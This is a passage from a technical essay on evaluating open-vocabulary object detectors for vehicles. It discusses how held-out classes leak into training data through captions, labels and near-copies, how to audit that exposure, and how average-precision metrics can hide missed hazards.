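A class can be unseen in one of these ways and familiar in the others. If a developer deletes every caption that mentions mattresses, the pictures of mattresses remain, and a detector that learns by imitating CLIP can still learn from them. Whether those pictures count as leakage depends on what the test is supposed to withhold. The standard tests guarantee little beyond the missing boxes:

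| Test | No boxes | No image labels | No mention in captions | No similar picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO split, zero-shot version | yes | not guaranteed | yes, because it uses no captions | not guaranteed |
| COCO split, open-vocabulary version | yes | not guaranteed | no | no |
| LVIS split | yes | not guaranteed | not guaranteed | no |

Even the zero-shot version does not rule out earlier exposure to labels or similar pictures of the novel classes. Bansal and colleagues excluded COCO photographs that show novel objects from training, but detectors often start from a network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Those labels include breeds of cat and species of elephant, and cat and elephant are both novel classes in the COCO split. When Zareian and colleagues trained OVR-CNN without the ImageNet weights, its novel AP fell from 27.5 to 9.1. Base AP fell almost as steeply, from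 46.8 to 18.4, so the weights probably help mainly by improving image features for all classes.

### What OVR-CNN's captions contain

In the main OVR-CNN experiment, the captions describe the same photographs that the detector later trains on. For example, a photograph of a person holding a cat keeps the box around the person but not the one around the cat, and most of its five captions probably mention the cat. Both caption collections that Zareian and colleagues tried contain the names of all 17 novel classes. They did not study class names missing from the captions, which they called "unusual cases", although these may matter most for a car.

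The test photographs, at least, are mostly separate from the training ones, because the captions and boxes follow the same division into training and test images. But OVR-CNN is tested on COCO's validation images, and *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) reports that about 3% of these have a nearly identical picture among COCO's training or unlabelled images.

In another run, Zareian and colleagues replaced COCO Captions with Conceptual Captions, about 2.7 million images with text that a program had collected from the web. Novel AP fell from 27.5 to 16.7. The comparison cannot show that the 10.8-point drop came from losing leakage through captions of the benchmark's own photographs, because the web captions also mention all 17 novel classes. Neither run gives a score for classes that the captions leave out.

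The web captions are also noisier. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) compared the concepts named in captions with those that an image tagger found in the pictures, and found no overlap in 16.8% of the pairs in Conceptual Captions. The pictures also come from a different source, so they look less like the COCO test images. Base AP fell from 46.8 to 43.0 although the boxes stayed the same, which suggests that noise and the change of source lower AP somewhat by themselves. The relative drop was much larger on novel classes (39%, against 8% on base classes), but this would be expected even without leakage, because the detector learns the names of novel classes from captions alone.

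The run without captions, which had a novel AP of 4.4, does not isolate leakage either, because it removes everything the model learned about matching words to regions, not just the 17 names. A cleaner experiment would delete only the captions that mention cats and compare the result with a run that loses the same number of other captions. A third run would delete the photographs of cats as well. Comparing the AP for cats across the three runs would then show how much the mentions and the pictures each contribute. Zareian and colleagues do not report such runs.

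Zareian and colleagues compare each class's accuracy with how often its name occurs in the captions. The least accurate classes tended to have the rarest names, but they describe the correlation as "not very strong". Small objects such as knives and ties also did badly, which they attribute partly to the difficulty of matching a word to something that fills so little of the picture.

### Labelled pictures of held-out classes

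Zhou and colleagues do not state how many of the 337 held-out classes have image labels from ImageNet-21K in Detic's main test. Only 206 of the 1,203 LVIS classes lack such labels, so at least 131 of the held-out classes (337 − 206) have them, and the number may be much higher. The labels they extracted from web captions cover 992 LVIS classes, so by the same calculation at least 126 held-out classes have caption labels.

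One of their experiments shows how much a detector can learn from such labels. They replaced CLIP's embeddings of the class names with a classifier that learns every class from scratch, which left labelled images as the only source of information about the novel classes. Novel AP was 0 without image labels and 17.4 with them. With CLIP's embeddings, novel AP was 16.4 without the labels and 24.9 with them.

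The detector that scored 16.4 novel AP had still benefited from image labels, because its image network had already trained on ImageNet-21K. With a network trained on the smaller ImageNet-1K, novel AP fell to 13.6. AP over all classes also fell, from 30.2 to 26.1, so the larger dataset may simply have produced a better network.

Minderer and colleagues reserve "zero-shot" for "detecting categories for which no localized instances were seen during training". Under this definition, the training data can't include bounding boxes for those categories, but it can include captions, image labels and similar pictures.

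Even when researchers say they trained a detector without boxes for the novel classes, the claim depends on how thoroughly they searched for those boxes. For the LVIS test, Minderer and colleagues deleted training boxes whose labels match the name of a rare class. For a separate test on COCO, they also deleted synonyms and narrower terms, such as "girl" when "person" is held out, and then removed similar classes by hand. The training data for the LVIS test may therefore still have included some boxes of rare objects under other names.

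They searched Visual Genome, one of their training datasets, for copies of test images and removed about 6,700 images, nearly 8% of the dataset. A developer who skipped this check would have trained on those images and their bounding boxes.

### How accuracy changes with exposure

Udandarao and colleagues measured how performance depends on the number of times a concept occurs in the training data. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and counted the training pairs in which both the caption and the picture contain each one. Across ten CLIP models and 24 image generators, performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of this count:

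accuracy(c) ≈ a + b log₁₀ f(c)

Here f(c) is the count for concept c, and a and b depend on the model and the task. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 100 pictures of a concept give an accuracy of 40% and 1,000 give 50%, it takes 10,000 to reach 60% and 100,000 to reach 70%.

The trend might arise only because frequent concepts have more training images that resemble the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a dataset of 200 million and retrained. Accuracy dropped substantially, but it still rose with the logarithm of a concept's frequency. Frequency itself therefore probably matters, although some rare concepts are also hard for other reasons, such as the tropical kingbird, which is difficult to tell from other birds.

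Their tests cover classification, retrieval and image generation, but not detection. Something similar probably holds for detectors that use CLIP to name objects, and the weak correlation for OVR-CNN is consistent with this. Two limits matter for a car. The formula has no value when f(c) is 0, so it cannot predict how a model handles a concept the model has never encountered. The count also doesn't reflect the setting in which an object appears. "Mattress" may be a frequent word on the web even though few of the pictures show a mattress on a road.

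Copies of test images are a narrower form of exposure. Ramos and colleagues compared CLIP's embeddings of test and training images, treating a pair as identical if its cosine similarity was at least 0.98 and as nearly identical from 0.95 to 0.98. They found matches for 4.59% of the COCO test images in LAION, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images.

An openly available version of CLIP trained on LAION reached 67.65% accuracy on the 2,281 ImageNet validation images with near-identical copies in LAION. Its accuracy was 53.54% on the remaining images and 54.84% on a random sample of 2,281. The 14.1-point gap between the first two figures suggests that the model benefits from having trained on almost the same picture. Part of the gap may instead arise because widely copied photographs may be clearer or more typical than others.

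The effect on the overall score is small, because it equals the share of leaked images times the gap:

(2,281 / 50,000) × 14.11 = 0.64 points

Near-copies at this rate are therefore unlikely to explain a high average, but they could matter more for a rare class with few test images. If half of a benchmark's mattress pictures had copies in the training data, the same gap would add about seven points to mattress accuracy.

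### When leakage lowers a score

Leakage can also make a model look worse than it is, because exposure to a class helps only if the training signal is right. Some ImageNet validation images have a nearly identical copy in the training set with a different label. Ramos and colleagues report that ResNet-50, a standard classifier, was 31% accurate on these images, compared with 96% where the two labels agreed. Similarly, when a cat appears without a bounding box in OVR-CNN's detection training, the detector learns to treat it as background.

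A badly constructed split can also make a method appear to fail when it works. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) examined out-of-distribution detection on scanned documents, which means flagging documents unlike those the model trained on. This task differs from object detection. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that the method rates a random familiar document as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 0.5.

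The method scored 0.326 when memos served as the unfamiliar class. But the model had trained on memos, and the examples that defined "familiar" for the method also included them. The method correctly rated memos as familiar, and the test counted this as an error. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, the score rose to 0.911. The correction also worked for newsgroup posts, with 35 retrained models in all.

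It is easy to make the same mistake when testing a detector's "unknown" answer. Suppose a detector was trained on bounding boxes around ladders, and a tester removes "ladder" from the class list and treats ladders as unfamiliar objects. A method that looks for unfamiliar features may then fail to flag ladders because the detector has already learned their features. The test still shows what happens to objects missing from the class list, which Miller and colleagues define as "unknown". Testing whether the detector recognises unfamiliar objects requires classes that were absent from training.

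Balachandran also proposes a warning sign that does not require retraining the model. A leak is likely if a simple classifier with access to the labels separates the supposedly unfamiliar class almost perfectly, while every method without labels has an AUROC below 0.65. In a controlled trial with image classifiers, this rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. It has not yet been tested on object detectors.

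### An audit of exposure

An auditor with access to the training data can start by searching captions, tags and box labels for the name of each class in the safety claim, along with its plural, synonyms and any narrower terms. Udandarao and colleagues reduced all words to their dictionary form and built an index, which makes searching millions of captions fast. For names of several words, they counted every caption containing all the words, so "traffic cone" would also match a caption about an ice-cream cone in heavy traffic. An auditor should read a sample of the matches.

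Captions often leave out things shown in the picture, so the auditor also needs to search the images. Udandarao and colleagues tried several kinds of model for this and got the best results from an image tagger, which checks each picture for a given list of concepts. The search has to cover the data used to train every component, including the starting weights, CLIP and any teacher model that generated boxes.

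The next search is for near-copies of the test images. Ramos and colleagues chose similarity thresholds that keep false matches rare but miss many altered copies. In their trial, a threshold of 0.95 caught only 16% of images that had been cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered, so the true leakage rates are probably higher than they report. An auditor could lower the threshold, check the additional matches by eye and remove the copies from the test.

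With these counts, the auditor can group the classes by exposure and report a separate score for each group. Zhou and colleagues published a simple version for Detic, which covers base and novel classes together:

| Added training data | Classes | AP before | AP after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | with image labels | 30.6 | 33.5 |
| ImageNet | without image labels | 27.6 | 28.1 |
| Web captions turned into labels | with image labels | 30.1 | 31.7 |
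| Web captions turned into labels | without image labels | 29.5 | 28.6 |

Most of the improvement was in classes with labels, and in the run with web captions the other classes got slightly worse. A table like this for the 337 held-out classes alone would show how much of Detic's novel AP depends on labelled pictures. For a detector used in a car, the auditor would report the miss rate at the operating threshold instead of AP. Groups may also differ in difficulty, so it helps to include scores from a detector trained with boxes for every class. If that detector also does badly on the unexposed group, lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the low scores.

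Retraining without a class is the most direct test. For example, the developer deletes the boxes, tags, captions and pictures of mattresses, trains the detector again, and measures how many more mattresses it misses. As a control, the developer should also train a version with the same amount of unrelated data removed. Each version needs several runs because results vary with the random starting point. Balachandran used five for each class removed.

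Most existing experiments of this kind remove only boxes. In the OWL-ViT experiment, training with the boxes of rare classes raised rare-class AP by only 0.2 points. Minderer and colleagues also ran a test on COCO in which the detector searches for an object using an example picture instead of a name. AP was 49.1 on classes with boxes and 41.8 on held-out classes, averaged over four ways of choosing the held-out classes. Neither experiment changed the image–text data, so neither shows how well the detector would do without any exposure to the class.

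Complete removal is feasible for a model the size of OVR-CNN, which takes about 28 hours to train on eight graphics processors. It is much harder for OWL-ViT, some versions of which are trained on 3.6 billion image–text pairs. A developer could retrain a smaller model of the same design, but the result might not hold for the larger one.

The last test uses objects designed after every component's training data were collected, such as a new type of road barrier or delivery robot. The auditor should take new photographs, since pictures from the web may be copies of older ones. Ramos and colleagues note that CLIP's developers found overlaps of up to 21.5% between their training data and existing test sets, but none with the two they checked that were created after the training cut-off. A recent design does not guarantee that the training data contain nothing similar, since a new scooter still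 looks like a scooter. To test objects unlike those in the training data, the auditor could build some with unusual shapes and describe them in plain words on the class list, for example "orange foam wedge".

### When the training data are secret

Many detectors rely on models whose developers have not released the training data. An auditor can still test with objects that first appeared after the data's cut-off date, provided the developer discloses that date. Retraining without a class and searching the training data for copies require the developer's cooperation. The developer could, for example, run the auditor's searches and release only the counts.

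Public datasets can give a rough idea of which classes a secret one covers. Udandarao and colleagues found that concepts common in one web dataset tend to be common in others. The correlations between LAION, the largest dataset they compared, and three smaller ones ranged from 0.63 to 0.76. They then collected test pictures of 290 concepts that are rare in all the public datasets. The 40 CLIP models they tested, including some with secret training data, scored up to 20 points lower on these pictures than on ImageNet. Public counts therefore help predict where a model with secret training data will be weak, though the gap seemed to be smaller for larger models.

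This approach is better at showing that a class was probably seen than at showing that it was not. If "mattress" occurs in thousands of LAION captions, a secret web dataset of similar size very likely contains it too. But if a new type of barrier is missing from LAION, the developer may still have bought pictures of it. Without access to the data, an auditor should not accept a claim that a class was unseen unless the object is newer than the cut-off.

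### When exposure is a benefit

Supporters of these detectors can still argue that exposure benefits the people in the car, because a detector trained on thousands of pictures of mattresses should find mattresses more reliably. Whether this argument succeeds depends on the safety claim.

The reply is right for a claim about a specific, known hazard. If a developer claims that the detector misses fewer than 1% of mattresses in daylight within 80 metres, it doesn't matter whether the detector learned about mattresses from boxes, tags or captions. The claim should be judged by the miss rate on a large enough set of suitable test images. Those images must still be absent from the training data, because the detector will be processing new images on the road.

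Scores on the novel COCO classes only partly support the claim that an engineer can add any hazard to the list by name after training. They are relevant evidence for an object that appears in the training data about as often as cats and buses do, but much weaker evidence for a delivery robot that went on sale last month. Before relying on a new name, the engineer should check how often the name and pictures of the object appear in the training data, or test the detector on the object itself.

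The reply fails when the claim is that a detector copes with objects nobody anticipated. Past exposure to mattresses does not protect anyone from an object absent from the training data, and a high novel AP may reflect only exposure to the test classes. A developer who makes this claim needs results on objects without boxes, labels, captions or similar pictures in the training data, and neither the COCO split nor the LVIS split provides such results.

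## What an average precision score leaves out

Two detectors with the same average precision on novel classes can fail in different ways, even if neither was trained on the test classes. One may never find ladders, while the other finds nearly everything but often mistakes ladders for fences. Both may still be useful, but the usual scoring method hides particular failures. Several research groups dispute it, and most of the remedies they propose are easy for an auditor to copy.

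### Strong classes hide weak ones

A detector with an AP of 60 on nine classes and 0 on a tenth has an mAP of (9 × 60 + 0) / 10 = 54, the same as a detector with an AP of 54 on all ten. The first may be the better choice for sorting holiday photographs, but not for a car if the tenth class is "ladder". Reporting the AP for each class would show this difference and require no extra calculation, because those scores are already needed to calculate the mean.

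The mean also depends on which classes go into it. In *OV3D-Bench*, Gladkova, Peri and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that draw three-dimensional boxes from a single camera image. One detector, DetAny3D, had an mAP of 8.8 over the 82 classes of SUN RGB-D, an indoor dataset. Using the same predictions, they recalculated mAP for 5,000 random sets of ten classes and got an average of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 3.9. The ten easiest classes gave 38.9 and the ten hardest gave 0.0. Novel AP on a few held-out classes can therefore vary widely with the choice of classes, although results near the extremes are unlikely unless someone picks the classes on purpose.

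Some evidence also suggests that misses concentrate in a few classes. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched for pictures in which vision-language models, which answer questions about images, report objects that are not there. To confirm that an object was absent, the researchers ran OWLv2 and discarded every picture in which its confidence for that object exceeded 0.1. They then looked at ten of the remaining pictures for each of 380 objects. The object was visible in 5.2% of these pictures, and 7.8% were unclear. OWLv2 missed nothing in the ten pictures for most objects, and a few classes accounted for most of the misses. It missed clearly visible pots and taps, plush mice, coloured eggs and some very small mountain bikes.

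Most of the pictures did not contain the object, so the 5.2% is not a miss rate. The search also collects groups of similar pictures, so a single weakness may account for several misses in one class. Even so, this kind of failure would barely change an average over many classes.

### Several names on one object

The scorer calculates AP one class at a time and never compares the names that a detector gives to the same object. Take an image with a red car and a blue car, and suppose the detector finds both but cannot tell the colours apart. It draws two boxes on each car:

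| Box on | Name | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| red car | "blue car" | 0.6 |
| red car | "red car" | 0.5 |
| blue car | "red car" | 0.6 |
| blue car | "blue car" | 0.5 |

For the class "red car", the more confident box is wrong and the less confident one is right. Precision is 1/2 when recall reaches 1, so AP is 0.50. The same is true of "blue car", so mAP is also 0.50, even though the most confident label for each car is wrong. *How to Evaluate the Generalization of Detection?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example and calls this the inflated AP problem.

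The proposed remedy, NMS-AP, adds a step before scoring. NMS stands for non-maximum suppression, a common way of removing duplicate boxes. For each labelled object, the scorer collects the boxes that overlap it with an IoU above 0.5, regardless of the class names the detector gave them, and keeps only the most confident of those that overlap one another. In the example, this deletes both correct boxes, and mAP falls to 0. A detector that always gives the correct name its highest confidence loses only false positives.

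Yao and colleagues also built a benchmark, OVDEval, with about 20,000 images and nine tests. One test uses the ordinary COCO classes, and most of the others use class lists that include phrases that contradict each other. The relationship test changes the verb between a person and an object, and the negation test pairs phrases that differ only in the word "not". The table gives ordinary AP first and NMS-AP second.

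| Detector | COCO classes | Relationships | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP | 51.3 → 48.9 | 33.2 → 10.0 | 51.8 → 29.3 |
| FIBER | 49.3 → 46.8 | 31.4 → 14.5 | 57.2 → 28.7 |
| Grounding DINO | 55.3 → 52.5 | 35.3 → 10.7 | 67.3 → 52.5 |
| OmDet | 57.5 → 54.7 | 52.0 → 42.0 | 55.9 → 35.1 |
| Detic | 45.8 → 45.3 | 7.2 → 6.1 | 29.7 → 27.9 |

The correction changes how detectors compare as well as their scores. On negation, FIBER leads Detic by 27.5 points in ordinary AP but by only 0.8 in NMS-AP. Yao and colleagues explain that Detic's score drops little under NMS-AP because Detic already removes duplicate boxes internally. GLIP, by contrast, put both "cat that is sitting" and "cat that is not sitting" on the same cat.

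On the COCO classes, the correction lowers the score by at most three points. The drop is probably similar for a car whose list contains "car", "pedestrian" and "traffic cone". The problem becomes serious if an engineer adds phrases such as "person lying on the road" or "truck with an open door", where the software would react to the description as well as the object. NMS-AP also allows only one correct name for each object, so it deletes a correct answer if the list contains both "vehicle" and "car".

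### Class lists tailored to each image

Some benchmarks give the detector a list of only the classes that annotators found in each image. This is known as target-aware prompting, and it makes some errors impossible, because a detector with only "car" on its list cannot wrongly report a truck.

Suppose ten test images each contain a truck and ten others each contain a car. The detector finds every truck with a confidence of 0.8, but it also labels all ten cars "truck" with a confidence of 0.9. If the prompt list includes "truck" for all 20 images, the wrong boxes rank above the correct ones. Precision rises to only 10/20 when recall reaches 1, and the AP for trucks is 0.50. With target-aware prompting, the list for the ten car images does not include "truck", so the wrong boxes never appear and the AP is 1.00.

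A car's software does not know in advance what is in the road, so Gladkova and colleagues compared target-aware prompting with a fixed list of all the classes in the dataset. On ScanNet-200, an indoor dataset with 196 classes, target-aware prompting raised DetAny3D's mAP from 2.85 to 5.47, a factor of 1.9. On ARKitScenes, with 15 classes, it raised mAP from 19.92 to 21.47, a factor of 1.1. The factor of 1.9 is large mainly because the score with the fixed list was so low. The absolute gains were 2.62 points on ScanNet-200 and 1.55 on ARKitScenes.

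A much more accurate detector showed a similar gain. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that finds and outlines every object matching a short phrase. Compared with the ordinary test, scoring each class only on images that contain it raised the model's AP from 56.4 to 58.8 on COCO and from 52.4 to 54.7 on LVIS.

A gain of two or three points in mean AP can hide a large change in one class. On KITTI, a driving dataset with six classes, target-aware prompting left DetAny3D's AP for cars almost unchanged (42.0 and 42.1) but raised its AP for trucks from 26.7 to 37.4. Trucks account for about three fifths of the rise in the mean. Gladkova and colleagues attribute the difference for trucks to the detector confusing trucks with cars. Target-aware prompting would also remove a "truck" box on an empty stretch of road, an error that is more dangerous than confusing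 the two classes if the car brakes for it.

An auditor should ask for results with the complete list of classes that the car will use. The open-set test by Miller and colleagues lists only classes that are absent from the image, so its results are not comparable with results from the complete list.

### Finding an object and naming it

An engineer cannot tell from a low AP whether the detector missed the objects, misnamed them or drew too many false boxes. Gladkova and colleagues therefore report mAP alongside class-agnostic recall, the share of labelled objects that some box covers, whatever its name. The table gives both for two driving datasets. Cube R-CNN recognises only a fixed set of classes, so the researchers crop the image to each of its boxes and use SigLIPv2, an image–text model similar to CLIP, to select a name from the list.

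| Detector | KITTI recall (%) | KITTI mAP | Argoverse 2 recall (%) | Argoverse 2 mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube R-CNN with SigLIPv2 | 71.6 | 17.6 | 28.6 | 11.1 |
| OVMono3D | 72.9 | 16.0 | 27.9 | 2.3 |
| DetAny3D | 64.2 | 19.7 | 14.2 | 0.8 |
| WildDet3D | 59.7 | 19.9 | 32.6 | 4.8 |

On KITTI, the ranking by mAP is the reverse of the ranking by recall. A developer who chose the detector with the highest mAP would get the one that leaves the most objects without a box. The comparison is not quite fair to WildDet3D, because Gladkova and colleagues kept only its boxes with a confidence of at least 0.8 and used a much lower cut-off for some of the others. On Argoverse 2, the first two detectors find almost the same share of objects, but one has five times the mAP of the other.

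Gladkova and colleagues conclude from such differences that detectors are better at locating objects than at naming them, and that naming is the main bottleneck. Their best evidence comes from moving a detector to a new dataset. OVM3D-Det, with its boxes named by SigLIPv2, had a recall of 29.8% and an mAP of 16.6 on ARKitScenes when trained there. When trained on SUN RGB-D instead, it had a recall of 27.3% and an mAP of 3.0 on ARKitScenes. It still found nearly as many objects, so most of the drop in mAP must come from the names, the confidence scores or false alarms.

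They also argue, less convincingly, that naming must be at fault because recall is always higher than mAP. mAP counts false positives and weights each class equally, while class-agnostic recall ignores false positives and weights each object equally. The recall figures also use a very lenient IoU threshold of 0.15. If a predicted box is the right size for a 4.5-metre car but 3 metres too far away, the box and the car share 1.5 metres of a combined length of 7.5. The IoU is 0.20, so the car counts as found, although an error of 3 metres matters when braking.

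The best detector in the table left about a quarter of the labelled objects on KITTI and two thirds of those on Argoverse 2 without a matching box, so these figures do not show that finding objects is a solved problem for cars. Estimating depth from one camera is hard, though, and the same detectors might do better with ordinary two-dimensional boxes.

A confusion matrix shows which classes a detector assigns to the objects it has boxed, with a row for each true class and a column for each reported one. Gladkova and colleagues built these matrices from boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5, then merged the 267 classes in their datasets into nine groups, such as vehicles, people, seating and storage. Only 15% of the confusions were between classes in different groups. The detectors put vehicles and people in the right group 97% of the time, but they labeled 12% of barricades as people.

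This is fairly reassuring for driving, since a car's software will probably react in much the same way to a van and a small truck. However, the matrix covers only objects that the detector has boxed accurately, so a detector that misses half of all pedestrians could still have a perfect row for them.

### The wording of a class name

An open-vocabulary detector's results also depend on how the engineer words each class. Gladkova and colleagues ran five detectors on a fixed set of 500 images with 15 phrasings, including the bare class name, "a photo of a car", and longer versions such as "a detailed high-resolution photo of a car". On KITTI, WildDet3D scored 18.6 with bare names and 5.4 with the long descriptions, although both refer to the same objects.

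Detectors can be compared by how much their scores vary across phrasings, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. For example, a detector that scores 20, 16 and 12 with three phrasings has a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 3.3, so its variation is 20%. The measured variation was 34% for WildDet3D, 28% for DetAny3D and 20% for OVMono3D, but only 8% for Cube R-CNN with names from SigLIPv2.

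The likely reason is that the two systems use the phrase at different stages. In the SigLIPv2 version, the detector produces the boxes before any name is supplied, and the phrase only affects which name fits best. Suppose a region's similarity is 0.30 with "car" and 0.25 with "truck". If the longer wording lowers both by 0.08, "car" is still the better match. In WildDet3D, the phrase also influences which boxes the detector produces. WildDet3D was trained on short noun phrases, and Gladkova and colleagues suggest that it suppresses detections when the phrase is long. Its large training set, about a million images with 13,000 classes, did not prevent the problem.

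The drop to 5.4 is an extreme case, because an engineer is unlikely to type "a detailed high-resolution photo of a car" into a car's class list. The choice between "mattress", "debris" and "object on the road" is more realistic, but this experiment doesn't measure how much that choice matters. AP may also understate the effect of wording, because it doesn't change when the confidence of every "mattress" box falls by the same amount. The auditor should therefore measure the miss rate with the exact wording in use and a few plausible alternatives.

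### Objects that annotators overlooked

Labelling mistakes in the test images also affect the score. Suppose four mattresses are visible but the annotators boxed only two. A detector finds all four and ranks the unlabelled ones first and third by confidence. The scorer counts those two as false positives, so precision is 1/2 at the first labelled mattress and 2/4 at the second. The AP is 0.50, even though the detector made no mistakes.

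Augustin and colleagues found such gaps in the COCO labels when they examined POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is visible in a COCO image. PaliGemma, a vision-language model, answered "yes" to 137 of 4,500 questions for which the object was labeled absent. On a second look, the object was there in 35 of the 137 images, and the answer was unclear in another 31. About a quarter of the apparent errors were therefore mistakes in the labels. These mistakes affect less than 1% of the 4,500 questions, but as models make fewer real errors, label mistakes become a larger share of the errors the benchmark records.

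Missing labels can also make a detector look better than it is. If the annotators didn't label a mattress and the detector missed it too, the scorer does not count the miss. This is probably why NAN-SPOT's measured recall fell once its test images had more complete labels.

Correcting the first error takes little work because people need to check only the boxes that the scorer rejected. But this correction can only improve the detector's result. To find the hidden misses, annotators have to search the images again without seeing the detector's boxes.

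### Confidence across a thousand classes

AP is supposed to treat each class separately, but the scoring software also limits the number of boxes per image. On LVIS, the usual limit is 300 across all 1,203 classes, so boxes for one class can displace boxes for another. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Dave, Dollár and colleagues, 2021) shows the problems this can cause.

Their example, with cars and a mattress in place of abstract classes, limits the detector to two boxes per image. The detector finds two cars with a confidence of 1.0 each and a possible mattress with a confidence of 0.8. Its confidences are accurate, so the mattress is real 80% of the time. Keeping the two most confident boxes gives an AP of 1.0 for cars and 0 for mattresses, an average of 0.50. Replacing one of the cars with the mattress gives 0.5 for cars and an expected 0.8 for mattresses, so discarding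 a car detected with a confidence of 1.0 raises the average to 0.65.

The effect also appears on real data. Dave and colleagues took an ordinary LVIS detector and kept only the 10,000 most confident boxes of each class over the whole validation set before applying the limit of 300 per image. AP rose from 22.6 to 23.8 and AP on rare classes from 12.6 to 15.5, with no change to the detector. When they raised the limit to 10,000 boxes per image, AP on rare classes reached 19.8. The detector had already been finding rare objects, but boxes of common classes had taken their places within the limit.

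To stop this competition, Dave and colleagues propose Fixed AP, which allows up to 10,000 boxes per class and is the version that *VL-DINO* reports. On LVIS, special training losses for uncommon classes improved AP by up to 2.4 points under the old rule but by at most 0.8 under the new one. A method of sampling training images that had seemed to add 0.8 points lowered AP by 1.3 under the new rule.

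Fixed AP still does not check whether a confidence of 0.5 means the same for every class, which matters if the car applies one threshold to all of them. Suppose a detector returns these four boxes, and the test images contain one car and one mattress:

| Name | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| car | 0.9 | true positive |
| car | 0.6 | false positive |
| mattress | 0.3 | true positive |
| mattress | 0.1 | false positive |

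The true positive ranks first within each class, so both classes have an average precision of 1.00. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports a car that is not there and misses the mattress. Any single threshold low enough to keep the mattress also keeps the false car.

For this reason, Dave and colleagues also report AP-Pool, which ranks the boxes of all classes together and calculates one AP. In this example, precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.5 and 0.67 from there to 1, so AP-Pool is 0.83. AP-Pool weights every object equally, so common classes dominate it and an auditor can't use it to measure how well a model detects rare hazards. But a large gap between AP-Pool and ordinary AP would be a reason to check each class's confidence scores.

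The natural fix is calibration, which rescales a detector's confidence scores to match how often it is right. Dave and colleagues calibrated each class separately on the training images. The best methods raised AP-Pool from 27.8 to 29.5, but the pooled score for rare classes fell from 16.1 to about 13. When they calibrated on the validation images, which is possible only as an experiment, the rare-class score rose above 22. Calibration seems to work when there are enough boxed examples, but rare classes have few and novel classes have none.

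### Scoring the absence of an object

Meta's SAM 3 benchmark, SA-Co, gives much more weight to recognising that an object is absent. It pairs images and videos with about 207,000 different short phrases, many of which describe something plausible that is not in the picture. Carion and colleagues object that AP does not reward a detector for usable confidence values, so they discard every prediction with a confidence of 0.5 or less and calculate two scores from the rest.

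The first, pmF1, measures how well the detector locates objects and uses only pairs in which the object is present. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. The second, IL_MCC, considers only whether the detector reports the object anywhere in the image. MCC stands for the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

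TP counts images where the object is present and the detector reports it, TN images where it is absent and the detector stays silent, FP false reports, and FN images where the detector overlooks the object. The result is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing. The headline score is

cgF1 = 100 × pmF1 × IL_MCC

Suppose 50 images contain a mattress and 50 do not. A detector reports a mattress in 45 of the images that contain one and in 10 of those that do not, so TP = 45, FN = 5, FP = 10 and TN = 40. The MCC is (1,800 − 50) / √(55 × 50 × 50 × 45) = 0.70. If pmF1 is 0.80, cgF1 is 100 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 56.

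Scoring with cgF1 instead of box AP can reverse the ranking of two detectors on the same test images. On LVIS, a version of OWLv2 trained on part of that dataset had a box AP of 45.5, compared with 42.0 for LLMDet-L, another open-vocabulary detector. Their cgF1 scores were 30.2 for OWLv2 and 39.3 for LLMDet-L. These scores do not show how much of the reversal comes from the confidence cut-off and how much from false reports of absent objects.

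The order changes again on the most carefully labeled part of SA-Co, where OWLv2 scored 24.5 and LLMDet-L scored 6.8. SAM 3 scored 55.7, and Carion and colleagues estimate human performance at 74.0. Meta designed both SAM 3 and the benchmark, and much of SAM 3's training data came from the same annotation process, so its lead may be smaller elsewhere.

An experiment with SAM 3's training data shows why the two parts of the score are worth separating. Some training phrases named objects that were absent from the image and were chosen to be confusing. Carion and colleagues trained one version of the model with none of these phrases and another with 30 per image. pmF1 rose only from 62.4 to 62.8 out of 100, but IL_MCC rose from 0.44 to 0.68. A test that prompted the model only with objects in the image would have missed nearly all of this improvement.

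SAM 3 has a separate component that estimates the probability that the object is anywhere in the image, and it multiplies each box's score by that probability. If the probability is 0.6, a box that scored 0.8 drops to 0.48, below the cut-off. In a shorter training run, the component raised IL_MCC from 0.77 to 0.82 but lowered pmF1 from 65.4 to 63.4. This may be a good trade-off for searching photographs, but a car's engineers would first want to know which objects the detector no longer detected.

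For a safety case, cgF1 has some of the same faults as mAP. A detector with a pmF1 of 0.9 and an IL_MCC of 0.6 scores 54, as does one with a pmF1 of 0.6 and an IL_MCC of 0.9. IL_MCC treats a missed object and a false report alike, and it counts an image with two mattresses as correct if the detector reports only one. The cut-off of 0.5 may also differ from the threshold used in the car. The auditor can keep the method, which fixes a threshold and tests for absent objects, and ask for the separate counts behind the score.

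### What AP is good for

AP is still useful for research. A laboratory that publishes a detector does not know what threshold its users will choose, and AP covers all thresholds. Because each class counts equally, a detector cannot score well by detecting only cars and people. AP also lets researchers compare new detectors with old ones, which is why Gladkova and colleagues still report mAP.

Several of the faults also have little effect on COCO, the benchmark researchers use most. Raising the limit on boxes per image changed AP there by 0.1 points, the correction for competing names lowered it by at most three, and scoring SAM 3 only on classes in the picture raised it by 2.4. Large improvements also tend to remain when the metric changes. For example, a stronger image network raised AP on LVIS by 3.9 points under the old rule and 3.2 under Fixed AP.

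If two detectors are tested on COCO with the same class list and training data, a five-point difference in average precision is reasonable evidence that one is better than the other at that task. The comparison is less reliable when the class list is long, the phrases are contradictory, or the scores differ by only a point or two. It also cannot show whether either detector is good enough to use in a car.

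### Numbers to ask for

An auditor can ask the developer to fix the detector's threshold, class list and wording as they will be in the car, and then to report the following:

| Number | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Miss rate for each hazard | share of real objects that get no box with the right name |
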